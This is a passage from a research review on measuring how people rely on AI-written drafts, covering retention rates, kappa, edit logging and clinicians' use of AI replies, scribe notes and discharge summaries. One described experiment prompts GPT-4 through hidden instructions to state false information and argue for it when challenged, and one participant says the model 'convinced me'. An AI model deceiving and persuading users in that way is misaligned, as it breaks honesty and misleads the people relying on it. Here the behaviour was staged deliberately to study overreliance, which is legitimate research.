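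A retention rate is much more informative when someone has also checked the draft against the source. The analyst in the night-bus example kept 16 of 20 claims, or 80%. The claims divide as follows.

| Claims in the draft | Kept | Altered | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 true claims | 15 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 false claims | 1 | 1 | 0 |

She kept 83% of the true claims and 50% of the false ones. The gap between these rates shows how well she separated true claims from false ones, which the overall rate of 80% does not. However, two false claims are far too few for a reliable rate. The two claims she altered need to be checked again, because she corrected one and introduced an error into the other.

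Labelling claims by hand is slow, so researchers may want a language model to do it. They can give the model a claim and the final text, and ask whether the text repeats the claim, changes it or leaves it out. Before relying on the model's labels, they need two people to label a sample of claims independently, without seeing those labels. The researchers can then compare the model's labels with each person's, and the two people's labels with each other.

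Plain agreement is a poor test, because people keep most claims. If they kept 900 of 1,000 claims, altered 60 and dropped 40, a program that labelled every claim "kept" would be right 90% of the time and would never find a correction. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The program's kappa would be 0, because someone who always answered "kept" without reading anything would also agree 90% of the time.

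Fang and colleagues' results show how much percentage agreement and kappa can differ. They had language models use a checklist to decide whether a writer should accept a suggested continuation of a text, and compared the decisions with expert judgements on 1,200 examples. Agreement ranged from 69% to 82% across the models, but kappa ranged only from 0.15 to 0.25. If both figures compare the models with the experts, the best model's 82% was not far above the 76% expected by chance. Deciding whether to accept a suggestion is more subjective than deciding whether a date has changed, so a model might do better at matching claims, but researchers would still have to show that it does.

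Researchers should also report how well the model finds altered claims, since these include the corrections. If the model found 45 of the 60 altered claims but also wrongly labelled 45 of the 900 kept claims as altered, its error rate on kept claims would be only 5%, but half of the changes it reported would not be real. Researchers can test how well the model finds altered claims by changing a figure or a name in claims that people kept and counting how many of the changes it detects. A simple program that compares the numbers, dates and names in the two texts would be a useful second check, because it would not treat 4 March and 14 March as nearly the same.

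### What people would have written anyway

Overlap with an AI text is evidence of reliance only if it is greater than the overlap that would have occurred without the AI.

Welzel and Vincent measured this baseline in a short-story experiment in which each person did one writing task with an AI suggestion and one without. Similarity in meaning to the AI's text did not differ significantly between the two conditions, and the difference in shared words was small. Average Jaccard similarity was 0.108 with the suggestion and 0.093 without, so writers had about 86% as much overlap with the AI's text when they had not seen it.

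The difference of 0.015 was borderline significant (p = 0.050). Welzel and Vincent tested four measures and describe the tests as exploratory, so this result alone is weak evidence. Most of the difference came from one task, in which people judged a character's decision and the AI suggestion was a complete answer. Jaccard similarity in that task was 0.128 with the suggestion and 0.104 without. In the other task, people rewrote a scene and the AI gave only an outline, and similarity was nearly the same with and without it (0.087 and 0.082). Each task had only one kind of suggestion, so the experiment can't show whether the task or the kind of suggestion made the difference.

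The researchers had checked the suggestions for accuracy, so people who borrowed from them were not keeping errors. Word overlap may have missed much of the borrowing. Of the 37 people who reported using the suggestion, 22 said it gave them direction, and only ten mentioned its wording.

When people edit a draft directly, a baseline matters less for word counts, because people rarely reproduce whole sentences by coincidence, but it still matters for claims. If analysts who never saw the night-bus draft included nine of its 18 true claims in their own briefings, and analysts who had the draft included 15, the draft accounts for only about six of the 15. Kept errors are better evidence of reliance than kept facts. An analyst who had read the evaluation herself would almost never write that passengers rose by 14% when the figure was 4%, so if the 14% appears in her briefing, it almost certainly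 came from the draft.

Researchers can also compare how much people edit AI-written and human-written drafts. Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, gave 297 people abstracts of computer science papers to improve. Some were the published abstracts, and others were written by GPT-4o from extracts of the same papers. When participants did not know where the abstracts came from, they changed an average of 310 characters in the human-written ones and 245 in the AI-written ones, a statistically significant difference. When they were told the source, the averages were 248 and 211, and the difference was not significant.

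People who keep most of an AI draft may thus be treating it much as they would a colleague's. The amount of editing also varied widely. The standard deviation for the AI-written abstracts was 306 characters, more than the average, which suggests that most people made small changes and a few rewrote nearly everything. If so, the median would describe the typical editor better than the average does.

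Studies of personal writing need a baseline for each writer. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to write texts such as wedding vows and apology letters, with each person writing some alone and others by editing a model's draft. To compare style, they used an embedding model trained to recognise an author's style whatever the subject. Of the models they tried, it was the best at identifying which participant had written which unaided text, which is a sensible way to test a similarity measure before relying on it.

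Editing made the drafts sound more like the participant and less like the model. It also moved them closer to the participant's own style than to other participants' styles, so people were not just making the text sound more human. The edited drafts were still much closer to the model's style than to the participant's unaided writing, though participants felt the drafts represented their style just as well. These results cover only style, not whether people caught errors. An analyst could check every fact and leave the model's style unchanged, or rewrite the whole summary in her own voice and keep both false claims.

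### Recording the edits as they happen

Comparing the first and last versions doesn't show what happened in between. If the analyst changed 14% to 4%, then doubted herself and changed it back, the final text would match the draft, and she would seem never to have questioned the figure.

Ordinary word processors keep too little edit history for this purpose. Hazra and colleagues considered Microsoft Word and Google Docs for their experiment but found that both saved versions at fixed intervals, which lost many of the edits in between. A Google Docs add-on replayed every character but could not export the record. So they built an editor from the open-source software Firepad that stored the time, position and content of each edit.

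*Hylog* (Crotti, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides specialised programs for recording writing into two groups. Keyloggers record which keys a person presses and time them to the millisecond. Text loggers record the text as it appears on the screen. Text loggers are better at capturing pasted passages and other complex edits, but their timings are less exact, and they miss key presses that have no visible effect on the screen. Keyloggers can miss text that the person did not type directly. In Chinese, for example, people type a word's pronunciation in Latin letters and choose the characters from a menu. The version of Inputlog, a widely used keylogger, that Crotti and colleagues tested recorded the letters but not the characters.

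Researchers use the timings to identify pauses and bursts. A pause is a gap between keystrokes, usually measured from the release of one key to the press of the next, and a burst is a run of editing between long pauses. When one of Crotti's colleagues typed a short English sentence, the gaps averaged about a quarter of a second within words and half a second between them. A common threshold for a long pause is two seconds, much longer than the gaps in normal typing. This threshold is a convention, and a slow typist may exceed it without stopping to think. Researchers can check whether their results change with a threshold of one second or five.

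Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, applied this method to the logs from the abstract-editing experiment. The editors had studied computer science, but 80% were still students, so few were experienced scientists. After dropping 22 sessions in which people seemed to have used AI to edit, the researchers had 869 logs with 236,033 edits, about half of them from human-written abstracts. They counted a new burst after any pause longer than two seconds, or when the editor moved to a different part of the text. This produced 3,941 bursts, an average of about 4.5 per log.

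An algorithm then grouped the bursts by their pauses, cursor movements, types of edit and length of text affected. The researchers named the resulting 16 groups and sorted them into four families:

| Family | Share of bursts | What the editor mostly did |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 30% | replaced text |
| Expansion | 28% | added text |
| Pruning | 23% | removed text |
| Restructuring | 19% | reworked longer passages with several kinds of edit |

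The number of edits in a log is a poor measure of how much text changed. A single deletion sometimes removes a phrase or more, while typing a new sentence takes dozens of edits.

The logs showed differences in how people edited that edit distance could not. Among people with at least a master's degree who were editing AI-written abstracts, restructuring fell from 38% of bursts when they had not been told that an AI wrote the text to 22% when they had, while substitution rose from 23% to 41%. Across all editors, the average edit distance for these abstracts fell from 245 to 211 characters, which was not a significant change. Da Silva and colleagues attribute the shift to a stigma against AI text. The logs cannot confirm this, because people might have restructured less for other reasons, such as expecting an AI's abstract to be well organised.

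The logs also don't show whether an edit made an abstract more accurate. Changing "4" to "14" and swapping one synonym for another both replace a single word, and only 9% of all bursts were that small. To tell corrections from style changes, researchers would have to compare each edit with the source.

### What a log leaves out

An editor's log covers only what people do in that editor. In their pilot studies, Hazra and colleagues found that participants were copying the abstract, editing it elsewhere and pasting the result back. The log then shows one large insertion and none of the edits made elsewhere. For the main experiment, they disabled copying, explained the rule with pictures, tested whether participants had understood it and warned that breaking it could lead to exclusion. They still dropped 22 of 891 sessions. Welzel and Vincent excluded seven of their 54 participants for using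 outside tools.

These restrictions make the record more complete but the behaviour less natural. At work, the analyst might paste a doubtful paragraph into a second chatbot, search the web for a figure or ask a colleague by email. A program such as Inputlog lets people write in an ordinary word processor, and a screen recording can show which other windows they opened. Both methods collect much more private information than a saved draft does, so an organisation would find them harder to justify outside a study with volunteers.

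Logs also record typing but not reading. In the abstract-editing experiment, the median burst lasted 16 seconds and the median pause before a burst lasted 34 seconds. The editor might have spent that pause checking the abstract against the research extracts, thinking about a word or looking at her phone. The extracts were always visible beside the abstract, so she could read them without doing anything the edit log would record.

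Parts of a draft that nobody edited are just as hard to interpret. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, built a writing tool that highlights the passages a writer has revised most often. They suggest that heavy revision may mean the writer struggled with word choice, and that a lack of revision may mean she paid little attention. In a summary, an analyst could equally leave a claim unedited because she looked it up and found it was right. A record of when she opened the source could help distinguish checking from inattention, but only if the source is in a separate window. Otherwise researchers would have to track her eye movements.

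## What edit records show when clinicians use AI drafts

Hospital staff write in electronic health records, the software that holds patients' charts and the messages patients send to their doctors. This software logs what staff do, so hospitals have unusually good records of how people edit AI drafts. Since 2023, some hospitals have used language models to draft replies to patients' messages, and others use them to draft discharge summaries and consultation notes. Researchers can compare these drafts with the text that clinicians sent or signed, but no one in the studies described here had a full list of the errors in the drafts.

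### What the software records

Several of the hospitals use health record software from Epic. At Stanford and at a Dutch hospital, GPT-3.5 sorted each incoming message into a category, such as medications or test results, and GPT-4 then drafted a reply from the message and parts of the patient's chart. Clinicians saw the draft when they opened the message, and could click one button to start from the draft or another to start with a blank reply.

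| Event | What the log shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| She opens a message that has a draft | the draft was on her screen | whether she read it |
| She starts from the draft | she clicked the button | whether she meant to |
| She starts with a blank reply | she did not edit the draft | whether she read it and borrowed from it |
| She sends the reply | the time and the final text | why it differs from the draft |

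The draft appears as soon as the clinician opens the message, so there is no separate record of when she reads it. The closest record is of her starting a reply from the draft.

The log also records times. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured read time from the clinician's last opening of the message to clicking a reply button, and write time from that click to sending the reply. Interruptions such as phone calls inflate both times, so researchers discard very long gaps. The Stanford researchers used a cut-off of 50 minutes, while the Dutch researchers discarded read times above ten minutes and write times above six.

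### One set of records, several rates of use

Garcia and colleagues followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in July and August 2023 and reported that the clinicians used 20% of drafts on average. The researchers divided the number of drafts each clinician used by the number of replies for which a draft was available, then averaged these rates.

Pooling the replies gives lower rates. The average clinician sent 79.3 replies, had a draft for 59.4 of them and started from the draft 8.6 times, which is 14% of the replies with a draft and 11% of all replies. The 20% is higher because it averages clinicians' individual rates, so a doctor who answered three messages counts as much as a nurse who answered 300. Doctors and other senior practitioners in gastroenterology used an average of 1.1 of their 12.9 drafts, or 9%, but the average of their individual rates was 24%. Ten gastroenterology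 nurses together used about 450 drafts, around a third of all the drafts used.

The main question about the New York data is how to count messages that nobody answered. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports an audit of the logs of 75 health professionals from October 2023 to August 2024. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response. The overall rate of use was 19.4%. According to *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, NYU Tandon's account of the audit, this is the share of cases with a displayed draft in which the professional chose to start from it.

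The 19.4% must be roughly a share of the answered messages. Professionals answered only 20% of messages, so if it were a share of all the drafts, they would have started nearly every reply from a draft. For every 1,000 messages, the software wrote 1,000 drafts and professionals sent about 200 replies, about 39 of which started from a draft. They used about 4% of all the drafts.

Of the other 961 drafts, about 800 were for messages that nobody answered, perhaps because the patient was only saying thank you or because someone phoned instead. Professionals rejected the draft and wrote their own reply in only about 161 cases. The 4% rate is useful to a hospital that wants to know how much unneeded text its staff have to scroll past. The 19.4% rate is the right one for studying reliance, because only people who replied had to choose between the draft and their own words.

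Clinicians may also start from a draft and then delete most of it. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) covers 919 replies that 100 clinicians sent from a large Dutch academic hospital between March and June 2024. The clinicians started from the draft in 529 replies (58%), but only 227 of those kept 10% or more of the draft's text, by the researchers' measure.

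| Study | What the researchers counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues | replies started from a draft | all replies | 11% |
| Garcia and colleagues | replies started from a draft | replies that had a draft | 14% |
| Garcia and colleagues | replies started from a draft | each clinician's replies that had a draft, then averaged | 20% |
| NYU Tandon | replies started from a draft | all drafts written | about 4% |
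| NYU Tandon | replies started from a draft | answered messages | 19.4% |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | replies started from a draft | all replies | 58% |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | replies that kept 10% or more of the draft | replies started from a draft | 43% |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | replies that kept 10% or more of the draft | all replies | 25% |

The Dutch clinicians also sent only about nine replies each in 16 weeks, whereas the Stanford clinicians averaged 79 in five weeks. Clinicians who answer few messages may be more willing to try a new feature than those who clear an inbox every day. Rates also varied within the Dutch hospital, from 21% of replies in oncology to 100% in orthopaedics, though some departments sent fewer than 40 replies.

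*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study by Afshar and colleagues in which use of AI drafts rose from 17.5% to 35.8% at a later follow-up. By then the study had added 17 nurses to its 27 physicians, so the rise may reflect a change in who was answering the messages.

### How much of a draft reply survives

The Dutch researchers compared drafts with sent replies using ROUGE-1, the share of the draft's words that reappear in the final text. The median was 0.86 for the 227 replies that kept 10% or more of the draft, 0.58 for the other 302 replies started from a draft, and 0.16 for replies started from blank. The 0.16 is only a rough baseline for the overlap to expect when clinicians write their own replies, because those who started from blank could still see the draft.

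The middle figure is odd because replies that supposedly kept less than a tenth of the draft contained 58% of its words. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues sorted the replies by a second score, BLEU-1, which they describe as the share of matching words among all the words. The 302 replies in this group had a median BLEU-1 of 0.01. The drafts had a median of 50 words and the replies a median of 37, so two counts of shared words should not differ this much. This may be because the program scored runs of up to four words, the default in the toolkit the researchers used. A reply that shared many single words with the draft but no run of four would then score close to zero.

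The researchers suggest that some of the 302 clicked on the draft by accident and deleted it. If most had, their ROUGE-1 scores would probably have been close to the 0.16 for blank replies. Many may instead have heavily reworked the draft, in which case the rate of real use is higher than 25% and probably lower than 58%.

The paper also reports a "percentage of words adjusted", which was 18% for the replies that kept most text. This is the difference in length between the draft and the reply, divided by the length of the draft, so a clinician who replaced every word but kept the same length would score 0%.

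A measure of retained text can show heavy reliance on a draft even when the physician overruled it on the main medical question. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from San Diego, a 160-word draft to a patient whose pharmacy had a particular dose of a drug in stock. The draft offered to write a new prescription for that dose. The physician kept roughly three-quarters of the draft's words, including the remarks about the patient's holiday and vaccinations, but she replaced the offer with a worry about the dose's strength and side effects and asked what the patient thought.

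### Whether drafts save time

Reply times are easy to misread because clinicians choose when to use a draft. If they tend to use drafts for simple questions, those replies would have been quicker anyway. In New York, replies took a median of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, a 7% difference. In the Dutch hospital, the medians were 153 and 157 seconds, which was not a significant difference. When clinicians there used a draft, they spent longer before starting the reply (53 seconds against 34) and less time writing it (74 against 88).

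Tai-Seale and colleagues avoided much of this problem by counting every reply, whether or not the physician used a draft. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to get the drafts immediately or after three weeks, and compared the two groups with each other and with 70 colleagues who had not volunteered. Across 10,679 replies, physicians with access to drafts spent 21.8% more time reading and sent replies that were 17.9% longer. Their writing time was 5.9% lower, but the confidence interval ran from a 16.6% fall to a 6.2% rise. The extra reading time suggests that physicians looked at the drafts, although the log does not record whether they checked them.

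Garcia and colleagues found no significant change in time at Stanford, but their study could easily have missed a small one. If each draft used had saved 30 seconds, and clinicians used drafts for 14% of the replies that had one, the average time would have fallen by only about four seconds. They measured an average rise of 11.8 seconds, and the change varied too much between clinicians (a standard deviation of 104.6 seconds) for the study to detect a four-second drop.

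### Estimating edits that nobody made

In the largest of the message studies, no clinician edited an AI draft. For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians from January 2020 to September 2024, at a rural American hospital system that did not allow the researchers' models to be used on live messages. They used 144,000 conversations for training and drew their test sets from the other 2,000. Several models drafted replies to the test messages, and another model compared each draft with a clinician's reply, counting how many sentences the clinician would have had to delete and how many to add.

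The best draft-writing model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra instructions, scored 0.26 on a test set of 100 partly synthetic messages. Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that it would reduce clinicians' edits by about 26%. To see what this means, suppose the clinician's reply has ten sentences and the draft has 20, of which four match. These proportions are close to Gemini's results. The score is:

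2 × 4 ÷ (20 + 10) = 27%

The clinician deletes 16 of the draft's 20 sentences and writes six, which makes 22 changes. If none of the draft were usable, she would delete all 20 and write ten, which makes 30. The score is the eight changes she saves out of those 30. But a clinician who doesn't like a draft can start with a blank reply and write ten sentences, which takes 12 fewer changes than editing this draft. Deleting is quicker than writing, so the draft might still save time, but the score can't show whether it does.

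A draft can also score low without being wrong, because clinicians answer the same message differently. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it scored 0.24, slightly below the best model.

The models' drafts differed from the clinicians' replies in one consistent way. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions or training did so in 2% of drafts. The same models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies, and a draft that gives an assessment is of little use to a doctor who wants to ask a question first.

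Dartmouth's July 2026 announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, presents the work as a study of a portal that already uses AI. In its main example, the AI suggested that a woman with nausea might need to change her diet, and a physician "replaced" this by asking whether she could be pregnant. The system had no live drafts, so the physician probably wrote the question without seeing the suggestion. The example shows a worrying gap in the AI's reply, but it is not evidence that a clinician caught it. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses in the announcement that drafts will bring a substantial benefit only when physicians edit less than 30% of them.

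### Discharge summaries

A discharge summary is longer and has a clearer source, since the doctor can check it against the patient's chart. *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (epocrates, 2026) describes a ten-week pilot with 11 senior doctors at a Stanford hospital unit. Each night, software running on Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted summaries, checked them for hallucinations and emailed them to the doctors, with every statement linked to the note it came from. Across 384 discharges, 57% of final notes contained AI text. This figure does not show how much of each draft the doctors used.

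The pilot's safety review also collected detailed feedback on 100 summaries. Reviewers rated 88 as having no potential for harm, one as likely to cause moderate harm, and none as likely to cause severe harm. With a sample of 100, the true rate of severe harm could be as high as about 3%. Missing information was the most common problem (25%), followed by factual mistakes (20%) and invented content (2%). Some summaries left out events that happened after the software wrote its overnight draft, so more careful drafting could not have prevented those omissions.

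The ratings came from physicians, who can report only the errors they notice. The review is therefore better evidence that the drafts contained few obvious dangers than that the physicians caught the subtle ones. The 57% doesn't help settle this either, because a physician who used a draft containing an error may have corrected the error or missed it.

Edit rates for AI drafts are easier to interpret alongside rates for human drafts. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, published in 2025, reports that physicians who revised summaries of 100 hospital stays changed an average of 31.5% of the AI-written text and 44.8% of the text that other physicians had written. The researchers had asked them to bring the summaries up to a quality standard, so both rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, but the instruction was the same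 for both kinds of draft.

### Notes from AI scribes

Clinicians edit notes written by AI scribes much less than they edit draft replies. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians created 7,545 notes with a scribe, and the company that made it supplied editing figures for 960 of them. The median note had 9.0% of its words changed, and individual physicians' average percentage of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited.

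The company's formula divides the words added, deleted or substituted by the length of the final note. Additions therefore count as changes even if the clinician keeps every word of the draft. This matters for notes like those in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, a 2026 study of 248 notes. The median draft had 168 words, and clinicians added a median of 50 words and deleted none. For a note with exactly those figures, the company's formula would give:

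50 ÷ (168 + 50) = 23% changed

A measure of retained text would give 100%. Both figures are correct, but a hospital that compared its own 23% with another's 0% might think its doctors were more sceptical when they had only added more detail.

Averages also hide large differences between clinicians. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) compared drafts with final notes by counting everyday and clinical terms. Of 207 clinicians, 175 edited moderately and 28 edited heavily, and the heavy editors removed about eight times as many everyday terms on average as the moderate editors. The heavy editors were probably reorganising whole drafts, in which case their high counts reflect how they prefer to write notes more than how many mistakes the AI made. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026)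 also reports that editing varies by note section, specialty and individual.

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026) points out that similarity scores don't show what content changed, so researchers have started to look at the purpose of edits. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) draws on a collection of 30,000 consultations from 2023 to 2026 and splits the changes between each pair of drafts into "atomic edits", the smallest changes that share a single purpose. If a doctor corrects a dose and also shortens the sentence around it, this method records two edits with different reasons, whereas a word count would record one block of changed text. Researchers still have to infer the doctor's purpose from the changed words.

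### What an unused or unedited draft can mean

The same entry in a log can come from quite different behaviour.

| What the log shows | A careful clinician | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| She ignored the draft and wrote her own reply | read it and distrusted it | the draft answered the wrong question, or she never looked at it |
| She started from the draft and rewrote most of it | found several errors | disliked the tone, or clicked by accident |
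| She left the draft unchanged | checked it and found it correct | signed it without reading it |

Some evidence suggests that irrelevant drafts explain much of the low use. In New York, use rose from 12% to 20% over ten months as the hospital refined its instructions to the model, and staff preferred short, informative drafts. If general distrust of AI had been the main obstacle, better instructions should have made less difference. But staff may also have become used to the tool over that time. In the study by Afshar and colleagues, better instructions led to fewer "thumbs down" ratings but no increase in use.

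Unedited drafts are even harder to interpret. They are rare in patient messaging. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, conclude that drafts in live pilots nearly always needed editing before clinicians sent them. Unedited drafts are common enough to matter among scribe notes. In the pilot by Taylor and colleagues, physicians rated 356 notes and reported an error that could cause serious harm in 19 of them (5.3%). If the same share of the 143 unedited notes had such an error, about eight of these errors would have gone into patients' records uncorrected.

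But the true number could be zero. Physicians reported no error that carried any risk in 68% of the rated notes, and only 15% of notes went unedited, so every unedited note could have been a sound one that the physician read and found no reason to change. The number could also be higher than eight, because physicians rated their own notes and could not report errors they had missed. To find out, someone would have to compare the 143 notes with recordings of the consultations.

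## Whether editing behaviour shows that errors were caught

Organisations can log edits to AI drafts every day at little cost, but they can't keep planting false claims in live documents. It would therefore be useful if something in the log, such as a long pause or a pasted paragraph, showed whether a reviewer had caught an error. Researchers have started to look for such signs, mostly in 2026. The signs they have found are better evidence of how much AI text reviewers used than of whether reviewers caught its errors.

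### Four cases

A reviewer can treat a claim in a draft in four ways that matter here. The examples come from the night-bus summary.

| Case | Example | Edit record | Planted-error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited and corrected | changes 14% to 4% | claim changed | error repaired |
| Edited, error kept | rewrites the sentence but leaves the 14% | claim changed | error missed |
| Untouched, checked and sound | looks up the 4 a.m. finish, finds it is right and moves on | claim unchanged | true claim left alone |
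| Untouched and unchecked | never looks the claim up | claim unchanged | error missed if the claim is false, true claim left alone if it is true |

An edit record can't distinguish the first two cases from each other, or the last two. Planting errors separates the first two, because the researcher knows that 14% is false. It helps less with the last two, because most claims in a draft are true, and a true claim looks the same afterwards whether or not the reviewer checked it.

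A log of what the reviewer opened and read would help with the last two cases, but without known errors it can't show whether her checking worked. She might open the evaluation, misread the table and leave the 14% in place. To separate all four cases, researchers in practice need to plant errors and log the reviewer's behaviour in the same study.

### An experiment with both

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, did both. They recruited 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22, to work with a chatbot running on GPT-4. They gave the model hidden instructions to state false information and defend it if challenged. The task appeared on the left of the screen and the chatbot on the right. A browser extension logged mouse movements, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, deleting and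 any period of inactivity longer than three seconds.

| Task | False information | How participants could check it | Overreliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert | a wrong ranking with invented reasons | common sense | how much worse the ranking was with the model than without it |
| Summarise a 700-word article about sneezing | 11 altered facts | the article | errors in the summary ÷ 11 |
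| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as admission prices | a web search | errors in the plan ÷ 20 |

Participants had 15 minutes for each task and did the ranking once with the model and once alone. Their rankings were significantly further from the experts' when they used the model, so the false advice affected them. The researchers rescaled this loss so that the person whose ranking suffered least scored 0 and the person whose ranking suffered most scored 1.

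The other two scores are retained-error rates, but participants may not all have seen the same errors. In the trip task, the model gave its false details when people asked about the relevant topic. Someone who asked about a few attractions might see four errors and keep three, scoring 3 ÷ 20, or 15%. Someone who saw all 20 and kept five would score 25%, even though she rejected three-quarters of the errors she saw and the first person rejected only one-quarter. A short summary would also score well if it left out the subjects the model got wrong.

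### From mouse clicks to behaviour patterns

After dropping incomplete logs, the researchers had 62 logs for the ranking task, 70 for the summary and 60 for the trip. They cut each log into windows of six different lengths, from 10 to 60 seconds. A new window began every second, so neighbouring windows overlapped heavily.

They then encoded each action in a window as 37 numbers giving its type, time, side of the screen and details such as the length of the pasted text. An autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress a sequence and then rebuild it, reduced each window to 64 numbers. Windows with similar behaviour should get similar numbers, and a clustering program grouped the windows whose numbers were similar. The researchers trained a separate network for each combination of task and window length, 18 in all.

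Each window carried the participant's overreliance score for the whole task. A cluster's level of overreliance was therefore the average score of the windows in it. The program found 154 clusters, which the researchers narrowed down in two steps:

- They kept 54 clusters in which the windows used to build the cluster and a held-out set of windows had similar scores.
- Of those 54, they picked out 18 whose scores were significantly higher or lower than the rest.

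The researchers examined the 20 windows closest to the centre of each selected cluster, worked out what the participants seemed to be doing, and identified five patterns.

| Behaviour | Task | Linked to more overreliance | Linked to less overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | trip | five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without revision | one to three times a minute, sometimes with edits after pasting |
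| Reading the task first | summary and trip | not found | scrolling through the task page near the start |
| Consulting the model's answer | ranking | returning to it for each item | reading it, then ranking the items alone |
| Finding a place to edit | summary | fast scrolling followed by a long copy or paste | placing the cursor precisely and making small changes |
| Hesitating before a question | ranking | a long pause, then typing and deleting in the chat window | not found |

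Only nine people showed the hesitation pattern, but it bears on whether doubt leads to correction. They questioned the model, with messages such as "But there is no air on the moon?", and still scored high on overreliance. One wrote that they had explained their disagreement to the model and "it convinced me". In Blanchard and colleagues' terms, these participants were sceptical but did not verify.

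Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking follow-up questions and clicks on sources to learn more about when people rely on a model. The hesitation pattern suggests that researchers should count the two separately, because a question to the same model isn't an independent check. Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to people sensing a problem but not checking outside sources. But the ranking task required participants to use common sense without outside information, so they couldn't have done so.

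### How far the patterns support the inference

Some of the link between pasting and overreliance comes from how the overreliance score was calculated. The score counted errors in the final text, and the model's text contained the planted errors, so people who pasted more of it would tend to score higher even if everyone checked equally carefully. To show that pasting without revision is a sign of poor checking, the researchers would have to compare people who had the same amount of AI text in their answers.

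The whole-task scores are a bigger limitation. If a participant looked up and corrected one admission price, then pasted in a false one eight minutes later, both windows would get the same score. The study planted errors and logged behaviour, but its analysis did not connect the behaviour around a claim with what happened to that claim. It therefore can't place any particular claim in one of the four cases, although the data might make this possible for the errors that participants saw.

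The number of windows also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A 15-minute log yields 891 ten-second windows, so 60 logs yield more than 53,000, but they contain only 60 people's scores. A significance test that treats each window as a separate observation will find differences between clusters too easily. The test for keeping clusters is only demanding if the held-out windows come from different people than the other windows, because two windows from one person have the same score.

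With 54 clusters and the usual 5% threshold, about three would appear to have high or low overreliance by chance. The researchers found 18, but this comparison again assumes that the observations are independent. Some clusters were also small, such as the seven people who returned to the model's answer before every item. The paper gives two different counts for several patterns, such as 32 and 36 participants for pasting.

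The researchers interpreted the patterns after finding them, then compared their interpretations with the participants' own accounts of their strategies, which they had coded using categories based partly on the same patterns. The accounts give the interpretations some support, but they covered a whole task in about two sentences and were sometimes vague. Asking participants to think aloud would have been more direct, but in pilot sessions people either stopped talking or found the task harder.

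Other explanations fit the patterns too. Participants might have pasted quickly because they were short of time, cared little about the result or knew too little to judge the answer. The researchers had also told them to use the model and warned that their pay might fall if they did not take the experiment seriously. Most participants were young people at university, so it's unclear whether experienced analysts who paste often are also likely to miss errors.

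Liu and colleagues call the patterns correlations and acknowledge that they have too little data to build a predictive model. They suggest using the patterns to trigger help, for example by highlighting names and numbers after someone has pasted several passages. This is a reasonable use of weak evidence, because an unnecessary highlight wastes only a moment of the reader's time. Using the same patterns to rate an employee's care would require much stronger evidence.

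### Timing alone

Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, used four datasets to try to detect overreliance from the size and timing of edits, without using the content of the text. They focused on what they call delegation, where a student pastes in an AI answer and makes a few cosmetic changes.

| Dataset | Size | AI use |
|---|---|---|
| CoAuthor, stories and essays | 1,447 sessions by 63 paid online workers | suggestions from GPT-3 |
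| RealHumanEval, short programming tasks | 243 participant records, with the code saved every 15 to 45 seconds | autocomplete and a chatbot |
| A 2019 programming course | 5.1 million keystrokes by 487 students | none, as the course predates these tools |
| Simulated delegation | 400 writing sessions and 150 programming sessions | nearly all of the text pasted, then lightly edited |

AI text usually came in larger pieces than people typed. In the writing sessions, AI insertions averaged 68 characters, while writers' own bursts of typing averaged 36. Programmers added an average of 188 characters in intervals that included AI code and 51 in other intervals. In the 2019 course, only 0.2% of the records contained a single insertion of more than 100 characters.

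Davalos and Zhang then trained a classifier to sort sessions into three groups: little or no AI use, ordinary collaboration with AI, and simulated delegation. It used eight features for writing and seven for programming, such as the largest burst and the share of text deleted. It correctly classified 91.8% of writing sessions and 79.4% of programming sessions. For simulated delegation, its F1 score was 0.998 in writing and 0.997 in programming. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of delegated sessions that the classifier found with the share of its delegation labels that were right. It mislabelled one of the 1,447 real writing sessions and one of the 219 real programming sessions as delegation.

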